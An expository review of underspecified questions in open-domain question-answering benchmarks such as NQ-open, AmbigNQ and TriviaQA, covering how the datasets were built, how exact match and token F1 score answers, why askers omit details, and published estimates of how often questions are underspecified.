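# Underspecified Questions as a Source of Error in Open-Domain Question Answering Evaluation

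## What is an underspecified question, and how are answers scored?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions on any subject without being given the document that contains the answer. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, each stored with one or more reference answers. A program compares a system's answers with these references. Several widely used benchmarks take their questions from search engine queries, where people tend to leave out details. An underspecified question is one whose wording does not make clear which of several answers the asker wants.

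"What is the population of New York City?" is underspecified because it has no date. The 2010 census counted 8,175,133 residents and the 2020 census counted 8,804,190, and each figure is correct for its date. "When did Justice League come out in Canada?" specifies the country but not the film. The superhero film opened in Canadian cinemas on 17 November 2017, and Zack Snyder's four-hour recut was released there on the streaming service Crave on 18 March 2021. In *Progressively Pretrained Dense Corpus Index for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Xiong, Wang and Wang (2020) found both questions while reviewing their system's errors.

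A *reading* is one complete interpretation of an underspecified question, with its own answer. The *missing constraint* is the detail that would select one reading, such as the date in the New York question or the work meant in the Justice League question. The *default reading* is the one most people would assume without that detail, which for New York is presumably the latest figure.

Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, call these questions "ambiguous", while *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) uses "underspecified" when reporting their findings. Philosophers of language are stricter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ambiguity notes that theorists often distinguish ambiguity from underspecification, vagueness and context sensitivity. For scoring answers, a different distinction matters more. *Selectively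 Answering Ambiguous Questions* separates uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty about what the question denotes, and a system with all the relevant facts would still face the second kind.

### What does not count as underspecified

Vagueness is the concept closest to underspecification. A word like "best" or "rich" has no sharp boundary, and the handbook chapter *Ambiguity and vagueness* stresses that vagueness and ambiguity have different causes and need different analyses. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, nevertheless count "best" and "richest" as underspecified because the asker has left out a standard. It seems reasonable to agree with them in part. If "richest" could mean highest revenue or highest market value, the asker could have named the measure, so the criterion is a missing constraint like any other. But if "best" is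 a matter of taste, the possible readings can't all be listed, and no reference answer would be fair.

Underspecified questions, which have more than one correct answer, differ from questions that rest on a false assumption. "When did Canada last win the men's football World Cup?" has no correct answer on any reading, because Canada has never won it. *CREPE* (2022), a study of questions with false assumptions, argues that a system can still answer them by pointing out the false assumption and correcting it.

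People can also write the same answer in two ways. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE", which mean the same thing. Some pairs are harder to classify as the same answer or different answers. "1982" and "October 1982" can both be true of one event, and whether "1982" is enough depends on how exact an answer the asker wanted.

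### Kinds of missing constraint

The table gives one example for each kind of missing constraint, with the questions spelled as people typed them. The place and criterion examples are from Huang and colleagues, and the rest are from *AmbigQA*.

| Missing constraint | Question | Readings and their answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When does the new family guy season come out? | Season 14: 27 September 2015. Season 15: 25 September 2016. Season 16: 1 October 2017 |
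| Place | Ok Google, what's the capital? | Of France: Paris. Of Canada: Ottawa. And so on |
| Entity | How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career? | Clay Matthews Jr.: 69.5. Clay Matthews III: 91.5 |
| Event | What season does meredith and derek get married in grey's anatomy? | The informal wedding: season 5. The legal one: season 7 |
| Property | How many episode in seven deadly sins season 2? | Leaving out the episode made for home video: 25. Counting it: 26 |
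| Type of answer | Who sings the song what a beautiful name it is? | The group: Hillsong Live. The lead singer: Brooke Ligertwood |
| Criterion | Who is the richest club in the championship? | Depends on the measure, such as revenue, market value or the owner's fortune |

*AmbigQA* also has a category for questions that combine two requests, such as one asking for both the British prime minister and the viceroy during the Quit India movement. The asker wants both names, so the question isn't missing any information.

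One question can lack several constraints at once. Huang and colleagues point out that the asker in the last row of the table also left open which championship and what year. The stored answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken, answered Leicester City and got no credit. In English football, "the Championship" is the name of the second division, and Manchester City has played in the first since 2002, so the stored answer cannot be right if the question is read literally.

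People do not always share a default reading of an underspecified question. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues had three raters judge answers to "who has the most superbowl rings", and all three called the question ambiguous. It could be about any person, including coaches, about players only, or about teams. Each rater gave a different rating to the team answer, the Pittsburgh Steelers. Two rated Tom Brady, the right answer for players, "definitely correct", although two coaches have more rings.

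### From Natural Questions to NQ-open

Many of the examples above come from Natural Questions, a collection that Google Research released in 2019. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues describe starting with queries of eight words or more that several users had sent to Google within a short period. They used simple grammatical patterns, such as a query starting with "who" followed directly by a verb, to filter out most queries that were not questions. They then ran each question through Google and kept it if a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. A pool of about 50 annotators reviewed the pairs of questions and pages, spending an average of 80 seconds on each pair.

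Annotators first judged from the wording alone whether a question was good or bad. A question was bad if it was ambiguous or incomprehensible, asked for an opinion, or had a clear false presupposition. If the question was good, they opened the page and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, that contained everything a reader needed to infer the answer. Where they could, they also marked a short answer within it, which was a name, a date, a number or a brief phrase. In the training data, annotators rejected 14% of the questions as bad and marked a short answer for 35%.

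The procedure did include a screen against ambiguity, but the annotators applied it when they were least able to spot any. "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" looks complete until one reads that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and went on general release in Britain and the United States on 16 November. Min and colleagues found that many ambiguities become apparent only after a search through Wikipedia. Once annotators had the page open, they could no longer choose the reading, because the search engine had in effect determined it by ranking that page first. This did limited harm in the original task, because the system received the same page and could use it to infer which reading the annotators had in front of them.

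Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) created the open-domain version in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* by removing that page, so that they could test systems that find their own evidence. They kept only the questions with short answers and dropped answers longer than five tokens (a token is roughly a word). Each entry then consisted of a question and a set of reference answer strings. This benchmark, now called NQ-open, has 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. Their system had to search more than 13 million blocks of Wikipedia text without being told which page the annotators had read. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, object that the task withholds the context from systems while the reference answers still depend on it.

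The test questions come from a part of Natural Questions that five annotators labelled independently, so a question can have more than one reference answer. But because all five annotators looked at the same page, their extra answers are more likely to reword the same answer than to cover another reading of the question. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate the question of where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle, they got 11 distinct, correct short answers, including "to the lungs", "the lungs" and "lungs".

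### Exact match and token F1

The two most common scores are usually defined as in *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For both, the scoring program first normalises the text by ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and in open-domain work it also ignores capitalisation. *Exact match* gives an answer 1 if it is identical to any reference answer after normalisation and 0 otherwise. A system's exact-match score is the percentage of questions on which it earns a 1.

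*Token F1* gives partial credit. It treats the system's answer and the reference as bags of words and counts the words they share. Precision P is the shared words divided by the words in the system's answer, recall R is the shared words divided by the words in the reference, and

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If there are several references, the best F1 among them counts, and the final score is the average over all questions.

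If the stored answer to the Harry Potter question is "16 November 2001" and a system returns the date of the premiere, "4 November 2001", exact match is 0 because the strings differ. The two dates share two of their three words, "November" and "2001", so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. A false date, "16 November 2002", also shares two of three words with the stored answer and gets the same F1. Token F1 rewards shared words, which is useful when someone writes "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" for "Michael Jordan" (F1 of 0.8) but close to meaningless when the answer belongs to another reading of the question.

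Exact match is harsh even when everyone answers from the same text. On SQuAD, where people answered from a given paragraph, one person's answer exactly matched another reference answer for only 77.0% of the test questions, with an F1 of 86.8%. Most mismatches involved inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Differences in wording therefore lower scores on any benchmark that uses exact match, and missing readings of the question lower them further.

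### From an omitted word to a wrong mark

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger discuss the query "what year did the us hockey team won the olympics". Suppose the person who typed it meant the women's ice hockey team. The query has ten words, so it passes the length filter. Google supplies the page on the United States men's national ice hockey team. Annotators accept the wording, open the page and mark 1960 and 1980, when the men won gold. Lee and colleagues' conversion drops the page and keeps the two years. A system then answers "1998", the year of the women's first gold medal, which would have satisfied the person who asked. Normalisation doesn't change the answer, and it matches neither reference, so exact match and token F1 are both 0.

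The women's team won again in 2018, and that answer would be marked wrong too. "Hockey" could also mean field hockey, another Olympic sport. No American team has won the Olympic field hockey tournament, so under that reading the question rests on a false assumption.

The stored answer is defensible if most people who type this query mean the men's team. In that case, 1960 and 1980 belong to the default reading, and a system that returns 1998 has misjudged the asker's intent. But the system has not made a factual error, and it receives the same zero as one that answers "1975". Boyd-Graber and Börschinger object that the people who build such tasks do not acknowledge the ambiguity, so systems earn a bonus for happening to make the same assumptions as the dataset. They do not blame the question or the practice of judging it against a page.

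### Quiz questions

The questions in Natural Questions come from people who did not know the answer, whereas quiz writers know the answer and have every reason to make sure that only one fits. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) gathered about 95,000 questions with their answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and removed those of fewer than four words as too simple or too vague. The average question is 14 words long. One asks for a film and gives the wartime campaign that inspired it, the sea where the campaign took place, the year of release and the genre (the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*). In a sample of 200 questions, 34% included a time frame and 73.5% specified a narrow type of answer, which are the kinds of detail that the searchers in the table left out.

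Quiz writers are trained to word questions so that they rule out unintended answers. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger quote a question about the television doctor Gregory House that begins "He's not Sherlock Holmes, but his address is 221B". Style guides tell writers to specify "month and year required" when a year alone is not enough. If a player still gives a defensible answer that the writer did not foresee, the player can protest. A panel of judges for *Jeopardy!* once accepted "endoscope" after such a dispute, but NQ-open has no equivalent panel.

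Lee and colleagues regard the clues that make quiz questions clear as a bias, because they make the right passage easy to find by keyword matching and nobody looking for information would have included them. But a question's wording does not always show whether its writer already knew the answer. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of the field's datasets, cites a SQuAD question about which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree. An annotator wrote it with the answer in view, but a college applicant might have typed the same words.

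Quiz writers also make mistakes. Huang and colleagues found a TriviaQA question that asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", as though these were one piece. Mendelssohn wrote the first and Wagner the second. The benchmark lists only Mendelssohn as correct, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was marked wrong when it answered Wagner.

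## Why do people leave out the time, the place or the thing they mean?

Searchers often leave out details that a quiz writer would include, and most published explanations for this are untested. Xiong and colleagues wrote that users type as few words as possible and do not notice the ambiguity. They inferred this from reading 50 of their systems' errors and did not study users. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, write that people want to save time or are unsure what they need, but they did not measure this either.

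Work in linguistics, library science and search research suggests four explanations: using more words takes effort, speakers rely on shared context, askers don't know the alternatives, and short queries were good enough when search engines returned a page of results. More than one explanation can apply to the same query.

### Words cost effort

Two early studies of search engine logs, *Analysis of a Very Large Web Search Engine Query Log* (Silverstein and colleagues, 1999) and *Real Life, Real Users, and Real Needs* (Jansen and colleagues, 2000), both found that queries averaged between two and three terms. People may keep queries short out of laziness, but they also had good reason to learn to be brief. Long or complex queries often brought back poor results, as Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*.

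Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) make the theoretical case for brevity in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*. They start from the linguist George Zipf's idea that if a single word, say "ba", could express every meaning, speakers would have almost no work to do and listeners would have to guess everything. They describe real languages as a compromise between clarity and ease. Short, common words are easy to use, but there are only so many of them. When context keeps two meanings apart, as it does for a run in baseball and a run in a pair of tights, one easy word can serve for both.

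They measure a listener's uncertainty about the meaning with Shannon entropy,

H(M) = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m),

where P(m) is the probability that the speaker meant m. Suppose the New York population question had only two readings, the latest count and the 2010 count. If both were equally likely, the uncertainty would be 1 bit. If context made the latest count 95% likely, about 0.29 bits would remain. Whenever context C carries any information about the meaning, H(M | C) is smaller than H(M). An efficient speaker therefore puts only the smaller amount of information into words, and anyone who later reads those words without the context will find them ambiguous. NQ-open puts its readers in that position.

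The evidence for the theory comes from dictionary words, not from queries or omitted dates. Piantadosi and colleagues found that shorter and more frequent word forms in English, German and Dutch had more meanings, as expected if languages reuse their easiest words. Their mathematical argument also assumes that speaker and listener are equally good at using context, which is doubtful when the listener is a search engine. The linguist Peter Svenonius, in *Language is only used for communication*, calls the argument seriously flawed, but that dispute is about Noam Chomsky's claim that language is not designed for communication. Even if Chomsky were right, a person could still shorten a query to save effort.

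The wish to save effort explains missing details in a two-word query better than it explains them in NQ-open, where questions had to be at least eight words long. "What is the population of New York City?" has exactly eight. Someone trying to save words would have typed "new york population", and adding "in 2010" to the full question would have taken only two more words. People who type "what is the" are probably not leaving out the year to save typing.

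### Context that the asker takes for granted

People may leave out these details because they seem too obvious to mention. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation follow a maxim of quantity, giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more. By that standard, a person who wants today's population doesn't need to add the year. Adding it might even mislead, because the listener would wonder what other year was in question.

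Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher, defined the shared background in *Common Ground* (2002). A proposition is common ground if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. For two people talking in the same room, today's date and the town they are in are usually common ground.

A search engine shares some of this background, since it has the date and often a rough location. Whoever typed "when does the new family guy season come out?" presumably meant the next season at the time, and the engine could rank its pages to match. The benchmark stores the words without the date, so a later reader finds three seasons that fit. On this account, the question was complete when the person typed it, and the benchmark's builders made it ambiguous by leaving out the date. This is an inference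 from Grice's and Stalnaker's work on conversation between people, and neither of them tested search queries.

People can leave out details that a chatbot remembers from earlier conversations. Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, quote a ChatGPT user who asked how much of each macronutrient (protein, fat and carbohydrate) a person should have. ChatGPT had saved the user's information from the day before and replied with a personalised guide. A search engine with no saved information would have had no details about the user from the same question.

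### Askers who cannot see the alternatives

Neither account fits someone who doesn't know there is anything to specify. Librarians knew this problem long before search engines. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) draws on interviews with librarians to describe four forms that a question takes. It begins as a visceral need, a dissatisfaction that the person can't yet put into words. It becomes a conscious need, a rambling description in the person's head, and then a formalised need, a clear statement of the question. The librarian hears the compromised need, which the person has reworded to suit what they think the library can provide. The librarian has to work back from this version, which is difficult because the person has to describe something they don't know.

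Nicholas Belkin made a similar point about computer systems in *Anomalous States of Knowledge as a Basis for Information Retrieval* (1980). People search because they recognise a gap or an inconsistency in what they know, which Belkin called an anomalous state of knowledge. They often can't say what would resolve it, so they can't give the exact request that some systems require.

Taylor relied on the experience of professionals, largely with inquiries more complicated than simple factual questions. The same thing probably happens with factual questions on a smaller scale. Min and colleagues' annotators often had to search Wikipedia to spot an ambiguity, so the person who typed the question probably missed it. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may never have considered that the premiere and the general release had different dates.

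### A results page lets the searcher choose

For most of the history of web search, people did not have to consider which time, place or thing they meant. A page of ten links can show both a film's premiere and its general release, or both the men's hockey team and the women's, and the searcher picks one. A short query only has to bring up a page with the right answer somewhere on it.

An experiment on car buying gives this explanation some support. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 90 people to a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing or to a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They ran the experiment in spring 2023, so its accuracy results are out of date. In each of five tasks, participants had to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The researchers counted how many relevant elements each query named, out of two cars, two measurements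 and the calculation of the ratio.

Queries to the search engine averaged 1.8 elements, and many named one car and nothing else. These users knew which measurements they wanted but left them out of the query, and found the figures on the pages they opened. Across the four routine tasks, search engine users chose the right car 92.3% of the time and language model users 95.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The underspecified queries took more time, with tasks averaging 3.4 minutes on the search engine and 1.6 on the language model.

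This result comes from one shopping task, and searchers with factual questions may behave differently. But people in the task left out details they had in front of them without losing accuracy, because they could read the results before they decided. A benchmark that accepts a single short answer does not allow for reading results before deciding.

### Do people specify more when they write to a chatbot?

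If results pages encouraged short queries, people should write more when they expect one direct answer, and in the car experiment they did. Queries to the language model named an average of 3.4 elements, nearly twice as many as queries to the search engine, and the gap widened over the five tasks. Spatharioti and colleagues assigned the tools at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from the kind of person who prefers chatbots. But some of it may come from the set-up. The tool could not hold a conversation, so users had to put everything into one message, and some pasted in the question from the instructions.

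Smaller studies also found that people write more conversationally to chatbots than to search engines. Bello and co-authors had 24 people do fact-finding and browsing tasks with both kinds of tool, and the prompts to the generative AI tools were significantly longer and more conversational. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, a 2025 study of 22 people, two participants said they preferred full questions for a chatbot and keywords for web search, and seven more did much the same without describing it as a tactic. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation* (2024) asked people to work out where pictures were taken. Questions made up 73% of their queries to a language model and only 17% of those to a search engine.

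A keyword query can be more specific than a full question. In the geolocation study, search engine users were more inclined to name particular entities and places. The question "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" could refer to either of two players, but the query "Clay Matthews III sacks" identifies which one is meant.

Mittal and colleagues came closer to measuring specificity. They randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google, with Google's AI summaries turned off, and to keep a diary for eight days. Each group started with 40 people, of whom 14 finished in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group. ChatGPT users described starting with a narrow or specified query in 32 of 98 diary entries, compared with 5 of 140 for Google users. The researchers warn against treating these counts as measurements, and all 98 ChatGPT entries came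 from the same 14 people. In one example, the user had given a rough height, weight and activity level. Such details improve dietary advice, but they wouldn't help a system identify which Clay Matthews a user meant.

Query length varies a great deal with the setting and the task. In the data behind *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), nearly 80% of the prompts had more than 20 terms. *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), a study of people looking for datasets, found averages of 21.8 words in one task and 33.5 in another. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) examined 1,000 real queries to a working Danish question-answering system and found a median of 5.5 words, with only 21% written as well-formed sentences. Danish writes compound nouns as single words, which lowers the count somewhat, but people clearly still type keywords into systems that could handle fuller questions.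 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote test queries for the same system with a median of 19 words, so testing on those alone would greatly overstate how much real users type.

Longer queries can also leave out important details. In *KuaiSearch* (2026), a dataset of shopping searches, longer queries were generally clearer about the product category but no clearer about the brand. Entropy over brands stayed between roughly 0.58 and 0.68 at every query length.

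The last task in the car experiment shows how such an omission can lead to a wrong answer. The instructions defined cargo space as the space with the rear seats folded down, but for one car the language model tended to give the figure with the seats up. A query could get the full five points for complexity by naming both cars, both measurements and the ratio, without mentioning the seats. Of the 30 language model users who sent only one query, 23 received a wrong answer and accepted it, and most of those 23 had pasted in the question. Overall, 47% of the language model users chose the right car, compared with 93% of the search engine users.

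People may also know more by the time they write to a chatbot. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *The New Shape of Search*, tracked the browsing of a panel of volunteers in the United States and Britain during February 2026. In 18.3% of chatbot sessions, people had searched or visited other web pages before the session but not after it, and in 10.5% they did so after but not before. The pattern was reversed for sessions built around a search engine, with 9.2% only before and 17.9% only after. Someone who has already read about a subject can more easily name the right film or season. That could account for some of the extra detail in everyday prompts, but Iannelli and Ai recorded only the timing of events and can't tell whether the browsing and the chat were about the same thing.

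Search engines and chatbots are also becoming more alike. The UCLA Anderson Review cites browsing data in which search queries of six to nine words were growing fastest, and reports that Google showed AI-written overviews for 57.9% of queries phrased as questions. Chatbots, meanwhile, turn long prompts into short web searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that these searches became more specific about time, place and entity from one round to the next. The new terms came from the conversation and from earlier results, so the final search may contain a date that the user never typed.

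None of these comparisons measured how often people state the year, the place or the entity in a short factual question. They show that people write more to chatbots and, in some tasks, include more of what they know. It is still unknown whether the questions in NQ-open would have been clearer if people had typed them into a chatbot.

### What the explanations predict about asking

A system could also ask the user a clarifying question to learn the missing constraint before it answers. How well this works should depend on why the constraint is missing.

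A person who left out a detail to save effort can supply it in a word or two if the system asks. But answering takes up the effort that the short query saved, so asking is worthwhile only if the system would otherwise have a fair chance of guessing wrong. A person who was relying on shared context can answer just as easily but may be irritated by the question. If someone asks for the population of New York, "In which year?" is a slightly obtuse reply, and a system that has today's date could give the latest figure and say which year it is from.

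People who are used to search results pages expect to see the options before they choose, so they will probably do better with a list of possible interpretations, or with two labelled answers, than with an open-ended request to be more specific.

The people Taylor and Belkin described are the hardest to help with clarifying questions. Asking "Do you mean the premiere or the general release?" doesn't help someone who doesn't know the difference, unless the system explains it, and even then the person may not care which date they get. But some people know a detail without realizing that it matters. In an example from Malaviya and colleagues, a user asks "Is coffee good for you?" and the system asks about hypertension. The user may never have connected coffee with blood pressure but can still answer immediately.

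People asking health questions often leave out details they know, such as their age and symptoms. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people tried a chatbot that asked about missing context, and they found it helpful. Those who preferred an ordinary chatbot mostly said their questions needed less narrowing down. In trivia questions about films and sport, the missing detail is usually a fact about the subject rather than the asker. Researchers who test clarifying questions often replace the person with a simulated user, a program that already has the intended reading. This works reasonably well for modelling someone who left out a detail they knew, but poorly for someone who never had a particular reading in mind.

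## How many benchmark questions are underspecified?

Published estimates of the share of underspecified questions range from about 10% to about 60%, and only part of that range reflects real differences between benchmarks. For questions from Natural Questions alone, estimates range from 16.5% to more than half. The researchers differed on who should judge a question and on whether to count an interpretation that nobody would notice without looking the subject up.

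### Searching Wikipedia for every answer

Min and colleagues report the highest count of underspecified questions in Natural Questions. To build their dataset, AmbigNQ, they paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to find every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions from NQ-open. The original Natural Questions annotators had seen one page per question, picked by Google. The AmbigNQ workers searched English Wikipedia themselves, and in most cases they ran several searches and opened several pages.

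A worker who found more than one answer had to rewrite the question for each, with as few changes as possible, so that only that answer would fit. For a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out, one version specified "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and the other "in cinemas". This rule discourages workers from padding the list of answers, because they have to name the detail that selects each one. A question about "the new season" of a long-running series could have many answers, so workers covered at most the three most recent events before 1 January 2018.

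Two workers independently answered each development and test question. A third, the validator, then marked their answers as correct or incorrect, or combined the valid ones into a new list. Validators could run their own searches and see the pages that the first two workers had opened. They skipped the 37% of questions on which both workers had given exactly the same answers. Each training question was answered by one worker and not validated.

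| Part of AmbigNQ | Questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development | 2,002 | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test | 2,004 | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

More than half of the development and test questions had several answers. When a question had more than one accepted list of answers, Min and colleagues counted the shortest. They think the share of questions with several answers is lower in the training set because a single worker misses more answers, and higher in the test set because NQ-open's test set contains disproportionately many difficult questions.

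Two workers often listed different answers to the same question. Min and colleagues compared the lists using an F1 score that counts whole answers instead of words. If one worker finds both Harry Potter dates and the other finds only the general release, the shorter list has precision 1 and recall 1/2 against the longer one, so F1 is 2/3. The average F1 over the development questions was 60.8%. If the workers agreed exactly on about 37% of those questions, their average F1 on the rest was about 38%.

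People agreed much more about answers that somebody had already found. Validators accepted everything the workers had written for 76% of questions. On a sample of 50 validations, the researchers' own answers matched the workers' with an F1 of 89.0%. So people can usually recognise a valid reading. This higher agreement is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because validators started from the earlier workers' answers and pages and could easily have missed the same readings.

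Min and colleagues also sorted 100 randomly sampled development questions by kind of ambiguity. Unclear references to events were the most common, at 39%, followed by properties (27%), entities (23%), the type of answer (16%), time (13%) and questions that combined two requests (3%). The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can have several kinds of ambiguity. The low share for time is a little surprising, since a missing date is the standard example of an underspecified question. The largest group consists of cases like the two weddings in *Grey's Anatomy*, where the wording looks complete to anyone who doesn't know that the event happened twice.

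### Smaller counts for similar questions

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) estimates that roughly 16.5% of NQ-open questions depend on context. It counts a question only if at least two of three annotators said the answer depends on when or where someone asks. A question that is ambiguous only because it could refer to two weddings would not qualify, but "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" does, because the answer was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014, although nearly everyone who asks it wants the current record holder. The 16.5% is therefore not simply a subset of the AmbigNQ count. It is also a poor measure of how often people leave out a place when they search. Zhang and Choi note that annotators often rejected questions that depended on a location because they could not agree on which location to assume.

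A language model can also judge the questions. In a master's thesis, *Who won the last elections?*, Huang (2025) had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, label 1,000 questions from Natural Questions as fully specified or underspecified. The model saw only the questions, without search results or stored answers, and labeled 30.0% of them underspecified.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, counted alternative answers that models had found without looking for them. Five models with a search tool each answered every question 16 times. Of the 49,938 questions, 15,000 came from Natural Questions and the rest from MuSiQue and 2Wiki, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. After rough filtering, 68.1% of the questions had at least one answer that differed from the reference. Four commercial models then checked whether the retrieved text supported each of these answers, and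 only 19.0% of the questions still had a valid alternative.

The 19.0% figure is probably too low, because this method can find a second reading only if one of the five models answers it. All five had trained on benchmarks with one answer per question, which probably steered them towards the default reading. They also searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so they could not find more recent answers. Checking the evidence does make the remaining alternatives harder to dismiss.

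### Readings that only research reveals

Huang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper grew out of the thesis, decided against using AmbigNQ's labels at scale for two reasons. Crowd workers may have applied different standards from one another, and their instructions were to list every plausible answer they could find in Wikipedia, which gives a much finer-grained idea of underspecification than other datasets use. Huang and colleagues therefore thought it would be unreliable to automatically label questions with more than one answer as underspecified without checking them by hand. They did use some AmbigNQ questions, but only uncontroversial ones that they had verified themselves.

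The thesis has some evidence for this. Huang asked a range of language models to label AmbigNQ questions from the wording alone, and they were 43% to 61% accurate, about what guessing would achieve. Inconsistent crowd work could explain the result, which is plausible given the low agreement between Min and colleagues' workers. But careful labels might give the same result, because questions like the Harry Potter one look complete to a model that hasn't searched.

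Whether such readings should count depends on the purpose. An estimate of how often people write questions that look unclear should exclude them, but they matter for scoring. A system that searches Wikipedia can find the premiere date as easily as the general release date, and it is marked wrong if the benchmark stores only the other one. AmbigNQ's larger count is therefore closer to the number of questions on which a benchmark could reject a correct answer, although many of those questions have a default reading that most systems would choose.

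Judges also apply different standards when the ambiguity is visible in the wording. In the thesis, a DeepSeek model labeled "Find the population of Australia in 2021" underspecified because it did not specify a source, a date within the year, or whether to use an estimate or a census figure. Qwen3-4B gave the same label to a request to say which continents five cities are in, because one of them, Istanbul, lies in both Europe and Asia. A Llama model made the opposite error, labeling "who is the present chief of army" fully specified although it names no country.

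Human labels are not a reliable standard either. The datasets Huang used label a request for the ten best rock guitarists of all time as fully specified, and a request for the ten best-rated restaurants in New York City as underspecified. Huang suggests that people recognise a commonly accepted ranking of guitarists, whereas restaurants have several established rating systems, but one could just as well argue the reverse.

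### Quiz questions, multi-step questions and templates

Huang and colleagues again used Qwen3-4B, this time with a short instruction that did not define either label. They ran it on 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and on all 824 questions in FRAMES. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and FRAMES is a 2025 benchmark for systems that have to find and combine evidence. In the preprint, the share of questions the model labeled underspecified ranges from 15.9% for TriviaQA to 53.4% for FRAMES.

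The upper figure later changed. The abstract that Huang and colleagues published in July 2026 gives the range as "16% to over 60%" and doesn't name the benchmark at either end. The preprint refers in places to five benchmarks but identifies only four, so the higher figure may belong to the fifth. It could also be a revised count for FRAMES.

TriviaQA probably comes lowest because quiz writers try to rule out unintended answers. Still, some of its questions have become underspecified over time. One asks which team has announced that it will leave Formula One at the end of the year, without saying which year. A reader would have known the year when the question was new. The stored answer is BMW, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both answered Honda.

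The thesis flagged 39.4% of HotpotQA questions as underspecified, compared with 30.0% for Natural Questions. HotpotQA's writers had the supporting articles in front of them, and Huang suggests that they may have left out the link between one article and the next. In one question, the writer states that a dependent territory is not politically part of the state controlling it, then asks what else such a territory can contain. The stored answer is "the flags", which hardly anyone could guess without the articles. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in MuSiQue, where 27.6% of the training questions had more than one valid answer. In questions of this type, different chains of reasoning can lead to different valid answers.

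Underspecification can be just as common in questions that no person worded individually. Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, audited two visual question answering benchmarks, E-VQA and InfoSeek. Each question comes with a picture, and the system has to look up facts about what the picture shows. They judged 59% of E-VQA questions and 47% of InfoSeek questions ambiguous. In E-VQA, 27.5% of questions lacked a place or did not say how precise a place to give, 21.5% lacked an attribute and 10% lacked a time. For InfoSeek, the figures are 30.3%, 17.3% and 2%. These add up to 49.6% instead of 47%, perhaps because some questions lacked two details.

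Ma and colleagues attribute the problem to how the builders produced the questions. E-VQA relies on templates, and InfoSeek's builders automatically converted database facts into questions, losing qualifiers in the process. "How big can this plant become?" could be about height or diameter, which have different answers. "In which country or region does this animal live?" is a less clear case, because "North America" and "United States" may both be correct and differ only in precision. An audit that didn't count differences in precision would probably find fewer underspecified questions.

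Ma and colleagues then repaired the benchmarks and tested seven systems on the old and new versions. They mainly changed the questions in E-VQA, and no system's score on it moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. That is a small effect, given that 59% of the questions supposedly lacked a necessary detail. Part of the reason may be that the systems often failed at an earlier step, because the initial image search ranked the right article first for only 13.4% of the questions.

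The effect was much larger on InfoSeek when a system had the right article. Ma and colleagues looked at 664 questions for which the system EchoSight had picked an article about the correct subject. Where the repair had changed only the question, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1%. The number of underspecified questions therefore doesn't directly show how much accuracy is lost, because the wording can matter only once a system is close to an answer.

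### Correcting for classifier error

The shares for TriviaQA and FRAMES come from a classifier, Qwen3-4B, that makes many mistakes. Huang and colleagues tested it on 855 questions that other researchers had labelled, about half of them underspecified, and it classified 71% correctly. On a set of 150 questions that an expert in formal linguistics had reviewed, it classified 77% correctly. Nine other models did no better overall.

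Errors of this size can distort a count badly, especially when the true share is small. Let *p* be the true share of underspecified questions, *s* the share of those that the classifier flags, and *a* its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of fully specified questions that it also flags. The share it flags in total is

q = sp + a(1 − p),

and solving for the true share gives

p = (q − a) / (s − a).

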